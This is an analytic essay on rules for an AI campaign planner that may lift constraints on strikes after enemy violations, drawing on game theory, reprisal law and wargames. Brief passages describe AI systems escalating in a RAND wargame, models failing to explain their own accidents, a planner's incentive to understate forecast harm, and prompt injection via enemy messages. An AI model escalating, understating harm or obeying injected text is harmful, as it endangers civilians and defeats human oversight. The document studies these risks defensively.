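Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers play the noisy game at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the match had a seven in eight chance of continuing. In the main version, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's final move, so they could not tell whether it was intended. Cooperating cost a player something and gave the other player 1.5 to 4 times as much.

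The table covers the version with the largest gain from cooperation. A "lenient" player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection, and a "forgiving" player started cooperating again after punishing.

| Share of moves reversed | Lenient | Forgiving | Cooperation overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

People were more lenient when errors were possible, and many wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. In the versions where cooperation could be stable, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. Few players used tit-for-tat, and Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-two-tats was common when the gains from cooperation were large, though a player who alternated between defecting and cooperating could have exploited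 it in every version.

Another group, estimated at 11% to 28% of players in the versions that favoured cooperation, waited until three rounds in a row had included a defection and then never cooperated again. Leniency at the start of an exchange therefore doesn't guarantee a later return to cooperation. A government that has let several strikes pass may feel that it has been patient enough, which is another reason to make the return to restraint automatic.

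Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a success, meaning a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. That supports the main effect they tested but does not confirm every percentage in the table. The players risked a few dollars, took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision and knew the exact error rate, whereas no wartime government knows how many of the enemy's strikes are accidents.

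### Three kinds of cooldown

A designer can place a cooldown before a response, between responses or at the end of a release, and each placement has different effects and weaknesses.

Waiting before responding slows a chain of retaliation but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of acts in it. If the planner's side waits three days before each answer and the enemy answers within an hour, a chain of ten acts takes about two weeks instead of nine hours. This gives investigators time to find out whether the first report was false. The wait also weakens deterrence, because the war may end before the answer comes. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the threat of an answer still deters a single strike when the answer comes three rounds later, but not four. The rule should also count every violation during the wait, not only the one that triggered it.

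A minimum gap between responses caps the pace of retaliation. With a seven-day gap, the planner's side can respond at most five times in a 30-day month, however many violations its detector flags. This protects well against a faulty detector or many staged incidents, but poorly against a determined enemy. If the planner's side can strike back only once every *k* rounds, an enemy that strikes in every round averages 5 − 4/*k* points. That average is 3.67 at *k* = 3, which already exceeds the value of peace, and 4.43 at *k* = 7.

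An enemy can exploit the cooldown by striking, accepting the retaliation, and striking again while the planner's side has to hold back. Over those three rounds it earns 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 points instead of the 9 it would earn by cooperating, and the planner's side earns 5. To prevent this, the detector can record violations during the cooldown so that the next response covers all of them. The cooldown then delays retaliation without reducing it, but one large response may alarm the enemy more than several small ones would have.

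Automatic expiry, like the 72-hour limit on approvals at the authorization gate, makes restraint the default, so someone has to make a new case for continuing. But commanders may rush to use an approval before it expires, and an enemy that knows the deadline can shut down its turbines and wait.

Expiry alone also fails to end an echo. If the enemy plays tit-for-tat, it will retaliate for the last strike made under the release, and the detector will report that retaliation as a new violation. The exchange ends only when one side leaves a strike unanswered. If the planner's side always does this, it reopens the loophole worth 10 points instead of 9. If it does this only when it started the exchange, it is following contrite tit-for-tat, which closes the loophole. When the two sides disagree about who started the exchange, contrition doesn't determine which side should stop, and only some generosity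 will end it.

### Circuit breakers without a referee

Stock exchanges use a cooldown called a circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices move too fast. *Preventing a flash war*, an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes something similar for military AI. The article draws on the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Exchanges could already halt the whole market, and after the crash they added halts for single stocks.

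The article suggests measuring escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military to build a circuit breaker into its AI systems. If the measure rose too fast, all of them would pause or scale back offensive operations, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

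The comparison fails on enforcement, as the article recognises, because no referee can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange can halt every trader at once. When an exchange halts trading, nobody loses by obeying and nobody can trade. The article cites the body that polices the chemical weapons ban as a precedent for a treaty. Its inspectors can count shells and watch workers destroy them, but an army could remove a breaker from its software the day after an inspection, and neither side would want to show the other its planning system.

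An aggressor could also exploit the breaker by seizing a city quickly, letting the measure of escalation cross the threshold, and having the treaty protect its gains during the pause. The article proposes better measures of escalation and a right to proportionate defence, but accepts that defenders may suffer short-term tactical defeats. A government that expects to be the defender is unlikely to sign on those terms.

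A breaker on one side only is more practical, and it is enough, without a referee, against an enemy that is merely answering strikes. In the simultaneous game, if two tit-for-tat players are striking each other every round, one of them can end the exchange by sparing for two rounds, whatever the other does. The enemy's last answering strike lands in the first of those rounds, and by the third both sides are sparing. A campaign planner could have a breaker that suspends new releases after, say, three exchanges in a week but leaves air defence and surveillance running. If the enemy keeps striking through the pause, the planner's side has suffered some damage but has learned that the strikes are not just retaliation.

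### Extortion

A subtler enemy might mix strikes and restraint so that the other side does best by tolerating the strikes. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described what are now called zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores. Young (2018) extended their method and found such relations throughout the repeated game. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) shows that tit-for-tat is the special case in which the two scores are equal. An extortionate version fixes a less equal split.

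For example, an enemy could hold its gain above the 1 point of mutual strikes at three times the other side's gain. With the payoffs used here, it can do this as follows:

- After mutual restraint, it spares with probability 11/13.
- After it spared and the other side struck, it spares with probability 1/2.
- After it struck and the other side spared, it spares with probability 7/26.
- After mutual strikes, it always strikes.

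The table gives the long-run averages against four rules that the planner's side might follow.

| Planner's side | Enemy's points | Planner's side's points |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.22 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Always spares | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against a side that keeps *g* at or below one third, extortion earns the enemy less than the 3 points it would get from peace. The enemy gains from extortion only if the victim gives in. But the planner's side earns more the more it forgives, so a planner that adjusted its own forgiveness rate to raise its score would drift towards sparing the enemy every time, which would train the enemy to keep extorting. People should set a fixed forgiveness rate that the planner cannot change.

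Extortion has a mixed record in tournaments. Two extortionists who meet strike each other indefinitely, and Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that zero-determinant strategies typically do badly in a varied field. They also found that strategies closer to the zero-determinant family tended to rank higher, especially with noise, but since tit-for-tat belongs to that family, this doesn't show that extortion helped. In a tournament without noise, Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's tournament strategies to Axelrod's field. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first and generous tit-for-tat with *g* = 0.33 came third, just ahead of tit-for-tat. Later work on evolving populations likewise found that extortion fails and generous versions can succeed. An enemy in a war, though, has to outlast one opponent rather than prosper in a population, and it may care more about being ahead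 than about its own total.

### Random draws, budgets and shrinking forgiveness

Random forgiveness works best against an enemy that studies the rule. Even if the enemy knows *g*, the probability of forgiveness, it cannot tell which strike will go unanswered. As long as *g* stays below the limit, it cannot gain more than it would from peace, however it times its strikes. Tit-for-two-tats lacks this protection because its leniency follows a pattern.

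Random forgiveness is politically difficult because a government can hardly tell a city without electricity that a random draw decided against a response. Ministers will be tempted to override the draw after the most visible attacks, and if they only override it in favour of retaliation, the real *g* falls towards zero. The program that holds the limit should make one draw for each violation finding and log the result so that nobody can quietly draw again. It should make the draw after the strike, because hackers who could read the draws in advance would know which strikes would go unanswered.

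A finite budget of pardons is easier to defend in public. The planner's side might pardon three violations and answer every later one. An enemy that learns the number can make at most three unanswered strikes, gaining 6 points while the other side loses 9. Accidents also use up the budget. If the enemy makes errors 1% of the time, about one 200-round war in seven will have more than three accidents, and the fourth will be met with plain tit-for-tat. A third party can also drain the budget by staging three incidents. Refilling the budget each month solves the problem with accidents but gives a patient enemy a fixed number of unanswered strikes every month.

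The planner's side can also become less forgiving with each violation. If it forgives the first with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/6, and so on, halving each time, the enemy gets less than one free strike on average, however long the war lasts. Glynatsi and colleagues describe a related program called Gradual, which answers each new defection with a longer run of defections, then cooperates for two rounds to calm things down. Its median rank was better than tit-for-tat's in noisy tournaments of fixed length.

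Shrinking forgiveness works badly in an echo, because every answer counts as another violation and both sides become less forgiving as the chain gets longer. If both halve their forgiveness as above, about 22% of chains that begin with a single error never end, whereas with a constant rate of one third every chain ends eventually. The calming rounds in Gradual address this problem. A designer can also set a minimum forgiveness rate. If *g* never falls below 0.1, the average chain stays below ten acts, and a calculating enemy still loses at least 0.7 points per strike once *g* reaches that minimum. Another remedy is to return *g* to its starting value after a quiet period long enough that an enemy gains little by waiting for it.

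## Limiting the scope of a release

Forgiveness and cooldown rules determine whether and when the planner's side responds to a violation, but not how much of the constraint a violation lifts. Many states chose the broadest release when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical and biological weapons in war. They reserved the right to ignore the ban towards any enemy that broke it, and some also reserved that right if the enemy's allies broke it. A single gas shell could therefore release a state from the whole ban against that enemy for the rest of the war.

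A narrow release permits only a few actions, such as strikes on two named substations within three days. This limits the damage if every other safeguard misses a false report. Under a general release, strikes could wreck much of a power grid before investigators corrected the report. A narrow release also leaves the enemy something to lose. Once its whole grid is open to attack, the enemy has little reason to spare the other side's remaining power stations.

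### Writing the scope as checks

An order to "release proportionate strikes on enemy power infrastructure" contains almost nothing a program can test, though a person would read it as limited. The table restates each part of the order as a condition that a program can check, with illustrative numbers.

| Dimension | Loose wording | Checkable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | power infrastructure | The target is one of six substations listed in the approval |
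| Place | near the front | The target and the whole area expected to lose power lie inside a mapped boundary |
| Duration | for a short time | Impact comes within 72 hours of approval, and the detector has not recorded that the enemy has stopped |
| Severity | proportionate | The high estimate of lost electricity, summed over all strikes, is at most 6,000 megawatt-hours |
| Number | a few strikes | All planners together have launched or reserved no more than two strikes, including this one |

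A plan must pass all five checks. A list of named targets is safer than a category, because a planner can interpret a category too broadly. The list is only as reliable as the database it comes from, so someone should recheck each entry before approval.

The boundary has to cover the effects of a strike as well as its aim point, since losing one substation can overload lines hundreds of kilometres away. It should also exclude neutral countries. Michael Schmitt's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (Lieber Institute, 2023) describes the Cysne arbitration of 1930, in which the tribunal ruled that Germany had acted unlawfully when it destroyed a neutral Portuguese ship in reprisal for British violations. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein thinks reprisals against the enemy's allies can be lawful, but the ICRC considers that practice no longer valid.

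Some real threats already specify where force will be used. The Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* (2025), by Francesco Romani, describes an example from the conflict between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Hezbollah warned that it would fire on Israeli towns it had not targeted before if Israeli strikes kept killing Lebanese civilians.

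In a cyber operation, malicious code planted during a release could cut the power weeks later, so the program should check when the effects will begin and end.

The limit on the number of strikes fails if the program counts only completed ones. Ten plans drawn up in the same hour would each be checked against a count of zero, and all ten would pass. The program should deduct a strike from the allowance when it approves a plan and restore it only if commanders cancel before launch. A missile that misses still counts, because the enemy sees an attack either way.

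Severity depends on a forecast, and the planner benefits if that forecast is low, so a separate model should produce it. The cap applies to total severity because two substations may back each other up, in which case losing both blacks out a city even though losing either one does little harm.

Even within these limits, the planner will look for the most effective plan, so before the minister approves a release, staff can have it search for the most destructive plan that passes every check. If nobody would defend that plan in public, the release is too broad.

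### How large an answer can be

Suppose the victim of a strike perceives *b* times the real harm and retaliates by doing a fraction *k* of the harm it perceives. The retaliation then does *k* × *b* times the real harm of the original strike. If both sides behave this way, the exchange shrinks only when *k* × *b* is below 1.

A government that responds with 80% of the harm it perceives probably believes it is showing restraint, but if it perceives the harm it suffered as 1.5 times the real figure, its response does 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the actual harm. If both sides respond this way, a strike that does 100 units of harm leads to responses of 120, 144 and then 173. The table shows the results for other values of *k* when *b* is 1.5.

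| *k* | *k* × *b* | Tenth answer, as a share of the first strike | Total harm, as a multiple of the first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 619% | no limit |
| 2/3 | 1 | 100% | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 35% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 6% | 4 |

If the two sides have different multipliers, the exchange shrinks when the product of those multipliers is below 1. If the enemy responds with 1.2 times the harm it suffered, the planner's side must keep its own responses below 83% of the actual harm it suffered.

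In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues found this kind of growth when six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. Each volunteer was told to apply the same force they had just felt, and did not know the other's instructions. The force grew by an average of 38% per turn, and after eight turns it was about 14 times the starting force. To make the force shrink, the volunteers would have had to aim for less than 72% of what they felt.

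The cause was that people underestimated the force they applied, not that they overestimated the force they received. In a second test, 12 people tried to reproduce a force on their own finger. They pressed too hard when they pushed directly but were much more accurate with a joystick that controlled a motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain roughly halves the sensation of a force that a person generates. In the formula, underestimating the harm one inflicts has the same effect as overestimating the harm one receives. But launching a missile is more like using the joystick, so the experiment gives no estimate of *b* for governments.

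Governments may also misjudge harm because they know their own dead by name but see the enemy's damage mostly in satellite images. A designer can keep *b* closer to 1 by choosing a physical measure of harm before the war, such as megawatt-hours of lost electricity, and having engineers outside the planning cell estimate it. This measure still misses a lot. For example, an hour without power does more harm in January than in May.

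An answer can also be too small to deter. In the power-station game, a single strike gains the enemy 2 points and a full answer takes away 3, so an answer must do at least two thirds of the original harm. If the detector finds only 86% of strikes, the minimum rises to 78%. With *b* at 1.5 and perfect detection, *k* must be between 0.44 and 0.67 to deter the enemy and still let the exchange shrink. If the enemy fully matches the harm it perceives and also has a *b* of 1.5, no value of *k* achieves both.

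Cautious estimates narrow this range further. Suppose engineers estimate that an enemy strike caused a loss of 8,000 to 12,000 megawatt-hours, and that the proposed response would cause a loss of 3,000 to 6,000. A careful designer compares the high estimate for the response with the low estimate for the strike, and 6,000 is 75% of 8,000. But the midpoints give only 45%, which is too little to deter the enemy in the game. Better damage assessment would help more than another safety margin.

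### Proportionality and the duty to stop

The law of reprisals is the oldest attempt to limit what one side may do in response to the other's violation. Its conditions are also useful for a release that permits attacks only on lawful military targets, although the law does not govern such a release.

A reprisal must be proportionate to the violation. According to Schmitt, the comparison is between harms, and the reprisal need not break the same rule or use the same means as the violation. The US manual's test is whether the reprisal is "unreasonable or excessive", which Schmitt calls highly subjective. Courts have mostly dealt with flagrant cases. In one, German units killed 2,100 Jews in alleged reprisal for the deaths of 21 soldiers. In the Naulila case, Germany answered one incident with six acts of reprisal. In the Martić case, rocket attacks on Zagreb killed seven people and wounded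 more than 200, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

No court has set a numerical ratio. If a proportionate response can do about as much harm as the violation, the law allows a *k* of about 1. Two governments that obeyed the law in good faith would then escalate whenever *b* was above 1. A designer should therefore set the planner's limit below the legal limit.

A reprisal must also stop as soon as the enemy complies. For a planner, compliance should therefore close the release even if time and permitted strikes remain, and unused strikes should not carry over to the next release. Schmitt adds that a government may take a reprisal only if it reasonably believes that the violation belongs to a series. Under tit-for-tat, a planner would respond even to an isolated strike. A designer who adopts Schmitt's condition needs a detector that estimates whether more strikes are likely.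 An enemy could exploit this by striking once every few months and promising each time to stop, but a few such strikes would be evidence of a series.

The law also disfavours counter-reprisals. A lawful reprisal is not a violation, so the enemy has no right to answer it with a reprisal of its own. If both sides agreed on the facts and the law, every chain would end after the first reprisal. In practice, Kalshoven writes, the enemy often regards the reprisal as plainly unlawful and retaliates, leading to a spiral. Schmitt points out that the enemy may retaliate in good faith because it believes its original act was lawful.

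A planner's rule can slow this spiral without settling who is right. It can treat the enemy's response to strikes made under a release as part of the same exchange, so that the response does not add to the number of strikes allowed. If the release permitted two strikes and the planner's side has used one, it has one left. An enemy that knows this could hit back harder once the allowance has run out, so the rule should treat a response as a new violation if it does clearly more harm than the strikes that prompted it.

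### Targets that no violation should open

Some targets are off limits whatever the enemy does. The 1949 Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, medical staff and hospitals, prisoners of war, and civilians in occupied territory. The 1954 Hague Convention forbids them against important cultural property. Additional Protocol I extends the ban to all civilians and civilian objects, food and water supplies, the natural environment, and dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. "Power station" is therefore too broad a category for a conditional constraint, because a military bound by the Protocol has to exclude nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams from every release.

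States and lawyers disagree about whether customary law also bans reprisals against enemy civilians in general. The answer matters for countries that never joined the Protocol or joined with reservations. Moir argues that such a customary ban probably exists. When governments voted on the relevant article in 1977, 77 of 94 were in favour and only France was against. Germany and Egypt had made declarations that seemed to preserve the option of such reprisals, but both have since treated the ban as customary. France's recent military manuals forbid these reprisals, although in 2022 France denied that a related ban on reprisals against the environment was customary.

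Britain and the United States still oppose a ban on reprisals against civilians. The United States cast the only vote against a 2007 UN resolution that recalled the ban, and its military manual describes the threat of reprisals as a significant deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. Moir concludes that both countries have objected so persistently that the customary rule would not bind them. Scott Sagan and Allen Weiner argued in 2021 that the United States had in effect withdrawn its objections and was now bound. New Paradigms Forum's *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?* disputes this. The ICRC is more cautious than Moir and sees a trend towards a ban.

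Dinstein and Schmitt take a middle position. They hold that civilians keep their protection because their rights do not depend on how their government behaves, but that not every civilian object needs the same protection. On this view, an American planner could perhaps lawfully receive a release for an empty civilian substation, but never for a residential district.

The safest design has two separate lists. The absolute list contains people and objects that stay protected whatever violation is found, and the program rejects any release that names one of them. The conditional list contains only lawful military targets that the government spares by choice, such as a power station that supplies an arms factory. British and American designers should put all civilians and civilian objects on the absolute list, even though their governments claim a right to make exceptions. Unlike a strike on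 a military target that also kills civilians, a reprisal against civilians uses their suffering as the means of pressure. In the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series*, Romani notes that the harm from reprisals often cannot be undone, so correcting a false report afterwards would not help the victims. A practical reason is that allies bound by the Protocol could not join in a plan that violated it.

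Limiting the release loses some deterrence, in line with the American argument, because an enemy with few spared military targets would risk little by bombing civilians. But the evidence that reprisals would deter it is weak. Moir writes that they tend to produce further breaches instead of compliance, and the US manual itself warns of "a vicious cycle of counter-reprisals".

### When a matching answer does not hurt

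An enemy may accept a capped response if it gains more from the strike than it loses from the response. Destroying the station that powers a missile factory could be worth 5 points to the enemy, so even a full response that takes away 3 would not deter that strike. A designer can set a higher cap in advance for the most valuable stations, but this makes a false release more harmful at the same stations where a third party would most like to stage an attack.

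The enemy can also choose a kind of violation that is hard to match. Suppose one country has five large power plants that each supply 12% of its electricity, while its enemy gets all its electricity from 300 small plants of equal size. If the enemy destroyed one large plant, a rule of one plant for one plant would hardly hurt it, because it would lose only a third of 1% of its supply. Matching the 12% loss would take 36 strikes, which would exceed any sensible cap and look like a major offensive.

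A better response may be to strike a different kind of target that the planner's side has also been sparing, such as a naval fuel depot. Lawyers call this a reprisal "not in kind" when the strike would otherwise be unlawful. The approval then needs its own list of targets, because permission to choose "something equivalent" would bring back the loose wording that the five checks replaced.

### Answering a cyberattack by other means

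Equivalence is hardest to judge when the response uses a different kind of weapon from the attack. Baliga and colleagues describe how the United States widened its options for responding to cyberattacks. In 2011 the Obama administration reserved the right to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace with diplomatic, informational, military or economic means, and in 2018 the Trump administration allowed for a nuclear response. In 2019 Israel apparently became the first state to respond to a cyber threat with direct military force, when it bombed a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers.

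Two attacks on the same kind of target can do very different amounts of damage. If hackers shut down a 500-megawatt power station for six hours, the country loses 3,000 megawatt-hours. If a bomb disables a station of the same size for 90 days, the loss is 1.08 million megawatt-hours, or 360 times as much. The bomb may also kill workers there. A planner that classified both attacks as "one power station disabled" would treat them as equal.

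The comparison should therefore be based on effects, including deaths and repair time, and the government should fix the method before the war. A sensible default is to answer a reversible attack only with reversible measures. The rule could allow physical force only after a cyberattack that killed people or caused lasting physical damage. This would rule out a full response to some harmful attacks, such as one that repeatedly shuts down a grid without breaking anything. For those, the rule could allow a stronger cyber response based on the total electricity lost over a month.

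Cyber operations can also exceed the scope of a release, because code written for one substation can spread to others that run the same software. If nobody can estimate the spread, the operation should fail the severity check.

### Why a weaker option can undermine deterrence

A narrow release gives the government a milder way to respond, but Baliga and colleagues show that such an option can leave the defender worse off. In their model, a defender who is unsure who attacked is tempted to retaliate with the weaker weapon, because a mistake with it does less harm. Attackers who would have faced the stronger weapon then have less to fear.

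The following numbers are invented to illustrate the result.

| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the attacker | 100 | 30 |
| Benefit to the defender | 50 | 40 |
| Extra cost if the target is innocent | 100 | 50 |

If only the strong response is available, the defender retaliates whenever the probability of guilt is above 50%. If both are available, it uses the strong one only above 80% and the weak one between 20% and 80%. An attacker whose probability of guilt is 70%, given the evidence, then faces a penalty of 30 instead of 100. The defender also retaliates at probabilities between 20% and 50%, where it would otherwise do nothing. This adds some deterrence, but more than half of those responses would hit an innocent party. The example holds the probabilities of guilt fixed, although in the full model they would change as attackers adjusted.

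In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence. This is a poor reason to prefer broad releases, because the model leaves out chains of reprisals, and Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture dangers such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. The model is more useful as a warning against giving the minister a choice of scopes, because in it a defender can benefit from committing in advance never to use the weaker weapon. A planner's rule can create a similar commitment by assigning one fixed scope to each class of violation. The minister can then approve or refuse that release but cannot respond to weak evidence by choosing a smaller one.

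Under the threshold formula, a small strike needs less proof than a large one only if narrowing the release reduces *F*, the harm from a false release, by a larger proportion than *M*, the harm from a missed violation. If a broad release has an *F* of 90 and an *M* of 10, its threshold is 90%. If a narrow release lowers them to 9 and 3, the threshold falls to 75%. But if the enemy would answer two strikes almost as fiercely as twenty, *F* might fall only to 60 while *M* falls to 3. The threshold would then rise to 95%, and the smaller strike would need stronger evidence, although officials will still argue that it needs less.

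## Announcing the rule, warning the enemy and admitting accidents

An enemy cannot see the checks that keep a release small, so when two substations burn, it has to guess whether more will follow. If the release is based on a false report, the enemy may not know that anyone has accused it of breaking a limit. A government can remove some of this guesswork with four messages.

| Message | When to send it | What the enemy learns | Link of the cascade it can break |
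|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | Before any violation | Which acts will lift the limit, and what will follow | The first deliberate strike |
| Warning | After a violation finding, before any response | That the planner's side blames it for a particular incident | A response to a false report |
| Stating the end | With the warning, and again when the strikes begin | How large the response will be, and what will stop it | The enemy's answer to the response |
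| Admitting an accident | As soon as the planner's side discovers its own error | That the strike was not policy | The enemy's answer to the accident |

Of the three measures, only the warning can correct the planner's side when it has misread an incident, because it lets the enemy reply before the strikes begin. A bare denial proves little, but the enemy may have evidence that the detector did not pick up, such as flight records for the night of the incident.

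Announcing what will end the response helps only if the enemy can meet the condition and the detector can confirm that it has, as with "no strikes on power stations for seven days". If the condition is "an end to aggression", which fails both tests, the enemy may conclude that the strikes against it will continue whatever it does.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

Enemies sometimes settle on a limit without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate also look for a limit that both will find obvious, such as a river, a border or a whole class of weapon. In the Second World War, the limit was no gas at all. A limit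 of "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, and each side would have guessed at different answers.

An enemy can recognize a limit such as "no power stations". But under a limit of "at most 6,000 megawatt-hours, from six listed substations", an enemy under attack cannot tell the permitted strikes from the opening of a general campaign. The need for recognizable limits is therefore in tension with the advice to define a release narrowly. A designer can ease this tension by keeping the detailed checks in the program and choosing targets that also fit inside a simple boundary. The government then announces only that boundary, for example "two strikes, both east of the river".

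Schelling's argument also explains why a partial release is risky without an announcement. Sparing the whole grid is an obvious limit, but no number of substations stands out as a natural place to stop short of attacking all of it. Once one side attacks any part of the grid, the other may assume that no limit remains.

The side using the planner has to observe the limit as the enemy understands it. The enemy will probably count an attack on the pipeline that feeds the turbines as an attack on the power station, however the limit is worded.

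### A warning that has failed

The law of reprisals requires a warning. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the Kupreškić judgment allows a reprisal only after a warning has failed to make the enemy stop its crimes, and the Martić judgment adds that the warning must be formal. A government that bombs the enemy an hour after warning it has not met the Kupreškić condition, because it has not waited to see whether the crimes stop.

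A rule published in peacetime probably does not count as the warning, since both judgments refer to violations that the enemy is already committing. A single strike that the enemy does not repeat therefore gives no ground for a lawful reprisal. In the power-station game, such a strike gains the enemy 2 points. If the warning stays in force, the enemy can make this gain only once, but if the government must repeat the warning after every quiet week, the enemy can make it every week. Neither judgment, as the guide quotes it, sets a period, so the warning should state one, such as 90 days.

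The law does not require such a warning for a release that opens only lawful military targets, but the practical reasons for giving one are the same. A short message is enough. It should identify the incident, summarise the evidence the government can safely disclose, set out what the enemy must do and by when, and explain how to reply. It should not name the targets, because the enemy could use the time to move air defences next to them.

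The legal condition concerns whether the violations continue, and a detector should apply the same standard. It should not treat an enemy's failure to reply as an admission.

### The apology in the trenches

Au and Nau took the idea for their tournament program from a First World War story that Axelrod quoted. A British officer heard shouting, went outside and found British and German soldiers standing on their parapets, the earth banks in front of the trenches. A salvo of shells landed but did no damage. Both sides took cover, and the British began swearing at the Germans. Then one German climbed back onto the parapet, called out, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt", and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

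Au and Nau think the apology worked because it was consistent with what the German infantry had done before. The British already had ample evidence that these soldiers wanted to keep the peace. It probably also helped that the Germans had been standing in the open when the shells arrived, which they were unlikely to do if they were about to attack. The speaker also probably gained credibility by risking being shot when he climbed into view of the angry British soldiers.

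Whether a victim believes that a strike was an accident depends largely on the attacker's past behaviour, even after an apology. Suppose, for illustration, that a side always apologises for an accident, and that after a deliberate strike it falsely apologises for an "accident" 80% of the time. An apology then multiplies the odds that the strike was an accident by only 1.25. If the British were already 90% sure that the salvo was an accident, the apology raised that to 92%. Between two armies with a record of broken promises, where the victim starts at 30%, the same apology raises it to 35%.

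This is a single anecdote, and the parallel with a campaign planner is loose. The infantry could explain the salvo but could not stop the guns from firing again. A defence ministry controls its artillery, so the enemy can reasonably expect it to do more than explain.

### What makes an apology credible

A deliberate attacker can easily fake an apology. An apology is stronger evidence of an accident when it comes with something that an honest side would offer much more readily than a liar. Suppose that 60% of honest sides would let neutral engineers examine the missile's flight data, compared with 5% of deliberate attackers. Such an offer would multiply the odds that the strike was an accident by 12, raising a victim's estimate from 30% to 84%.

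Inspection is risky even for an innocent side, since flight data may reveal how its weapon works. A neutral government would reduce that risk by examining the data and reporting only its conclusion. The side at fault can also show that it is standing down by grounding the squadron that fired or pulling a launcher back from the border. Satellites can confirm that a launcher has been withdrawn, but not that a planner's software is operating under restrictions again.

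Compensation is the easiest measure to analyse in the game. A side that strikes by accident gains 2 points over peace, just as a deliberate attacker would. Suppose it can avoid a reprisal that would reduce its score by 3 points by giving the victim *c* points.

- If *c* is above 2, a deliberate strike followed by an apology loses points, so faking an accident does not pay.
- If *c* is below 3, a side that made an honest mistake would rather pay than suffer the reprisal.
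- The victim also prefers any payment above 2. A strike followed by a reprisal leaves it 1 point worse off than peace, and a strike followed by compensation leaves it 3 − *c* worse off.

A payment between 2 and 3 therefore suits everyone except the liar. In contrite tit-for-tat, accepting the reprisal serves the same purpose. Real governments would struggle to agree on the amount, especially after deaths, and a wartime promise of money after the war is not worth much. Replacement transformers delivered within a month would be more convincing.

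Governments also dislike admitting fault, as the aftermath of the Minab school strike showed. An admission can bring lawsuits, embarrass commanders and give the enemy a propaganda victory, and it is believable because it can do the government this harm. It is most believable if the government makes it before the enemy has worked out what happened.

An enemy can use a false apology to gain time. It may bomb a power station, express regret, promise an inquiry and bomb another one two weeks later. An apology should therefore neither stop the investigation nor, by itself, change the strike's label in the log from "unknown" to "accidental". If an enemy's moves go wrong 1% of the time, the chance of three or more accidents in 50 rounds is about 1.4%, so a third apology should raise the detector's estimate that the strikes are deliberate. However, a badly trained army makes more errors, so this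 measure could wrongly suggest that its accidents are deliberate.

### How well machines read signals

Some of these signals may go to machines. RAND examined the problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which was based partly on a wargame. Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, described it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It was set in a future where China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

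The machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the exchange went on to kill people, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". Players also raised or lowered their systems' autonomy to signal resolve. This is a poor signal in practice because an opponent cannot see a software setting and could mistake the change for preparations to attack.

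RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The report presents this forecast as an implication, not a result of its game, and it predates language models that could read diplomatic notes. Today's models would have little trouble understanding a written warning, but unwritten signals, such as a ship turning back or a night without bombing, are harder. The language models in Payne's crisis games also never explained their own accidents.

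Remote control can make signals harder for people to read as well. Breaking Defense (2024) described a tabletop exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea, set six years ahead, in which the United States and China both deployed large numbers of unmanned submarines, ships and aircraft. A remote operator perceives much less than a crew on the spot, even when the link works. A crew might notice that an approaching boat has its guns covered, when the operator sees only the boat.

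A planner should receive enemy messages only after people have read them. Staff can enter the content in fixed fields, such as "claims accident" or "promises to stop by Friday". This blocks prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to a language model in text it will read.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

The most developed current proposals concern the United States and China. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report, summarises recommendations published in September 2026 by two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, to deal with a cascade much like one a campaign planner could start. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity,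 the other country mistakes the response for an attack, and it retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

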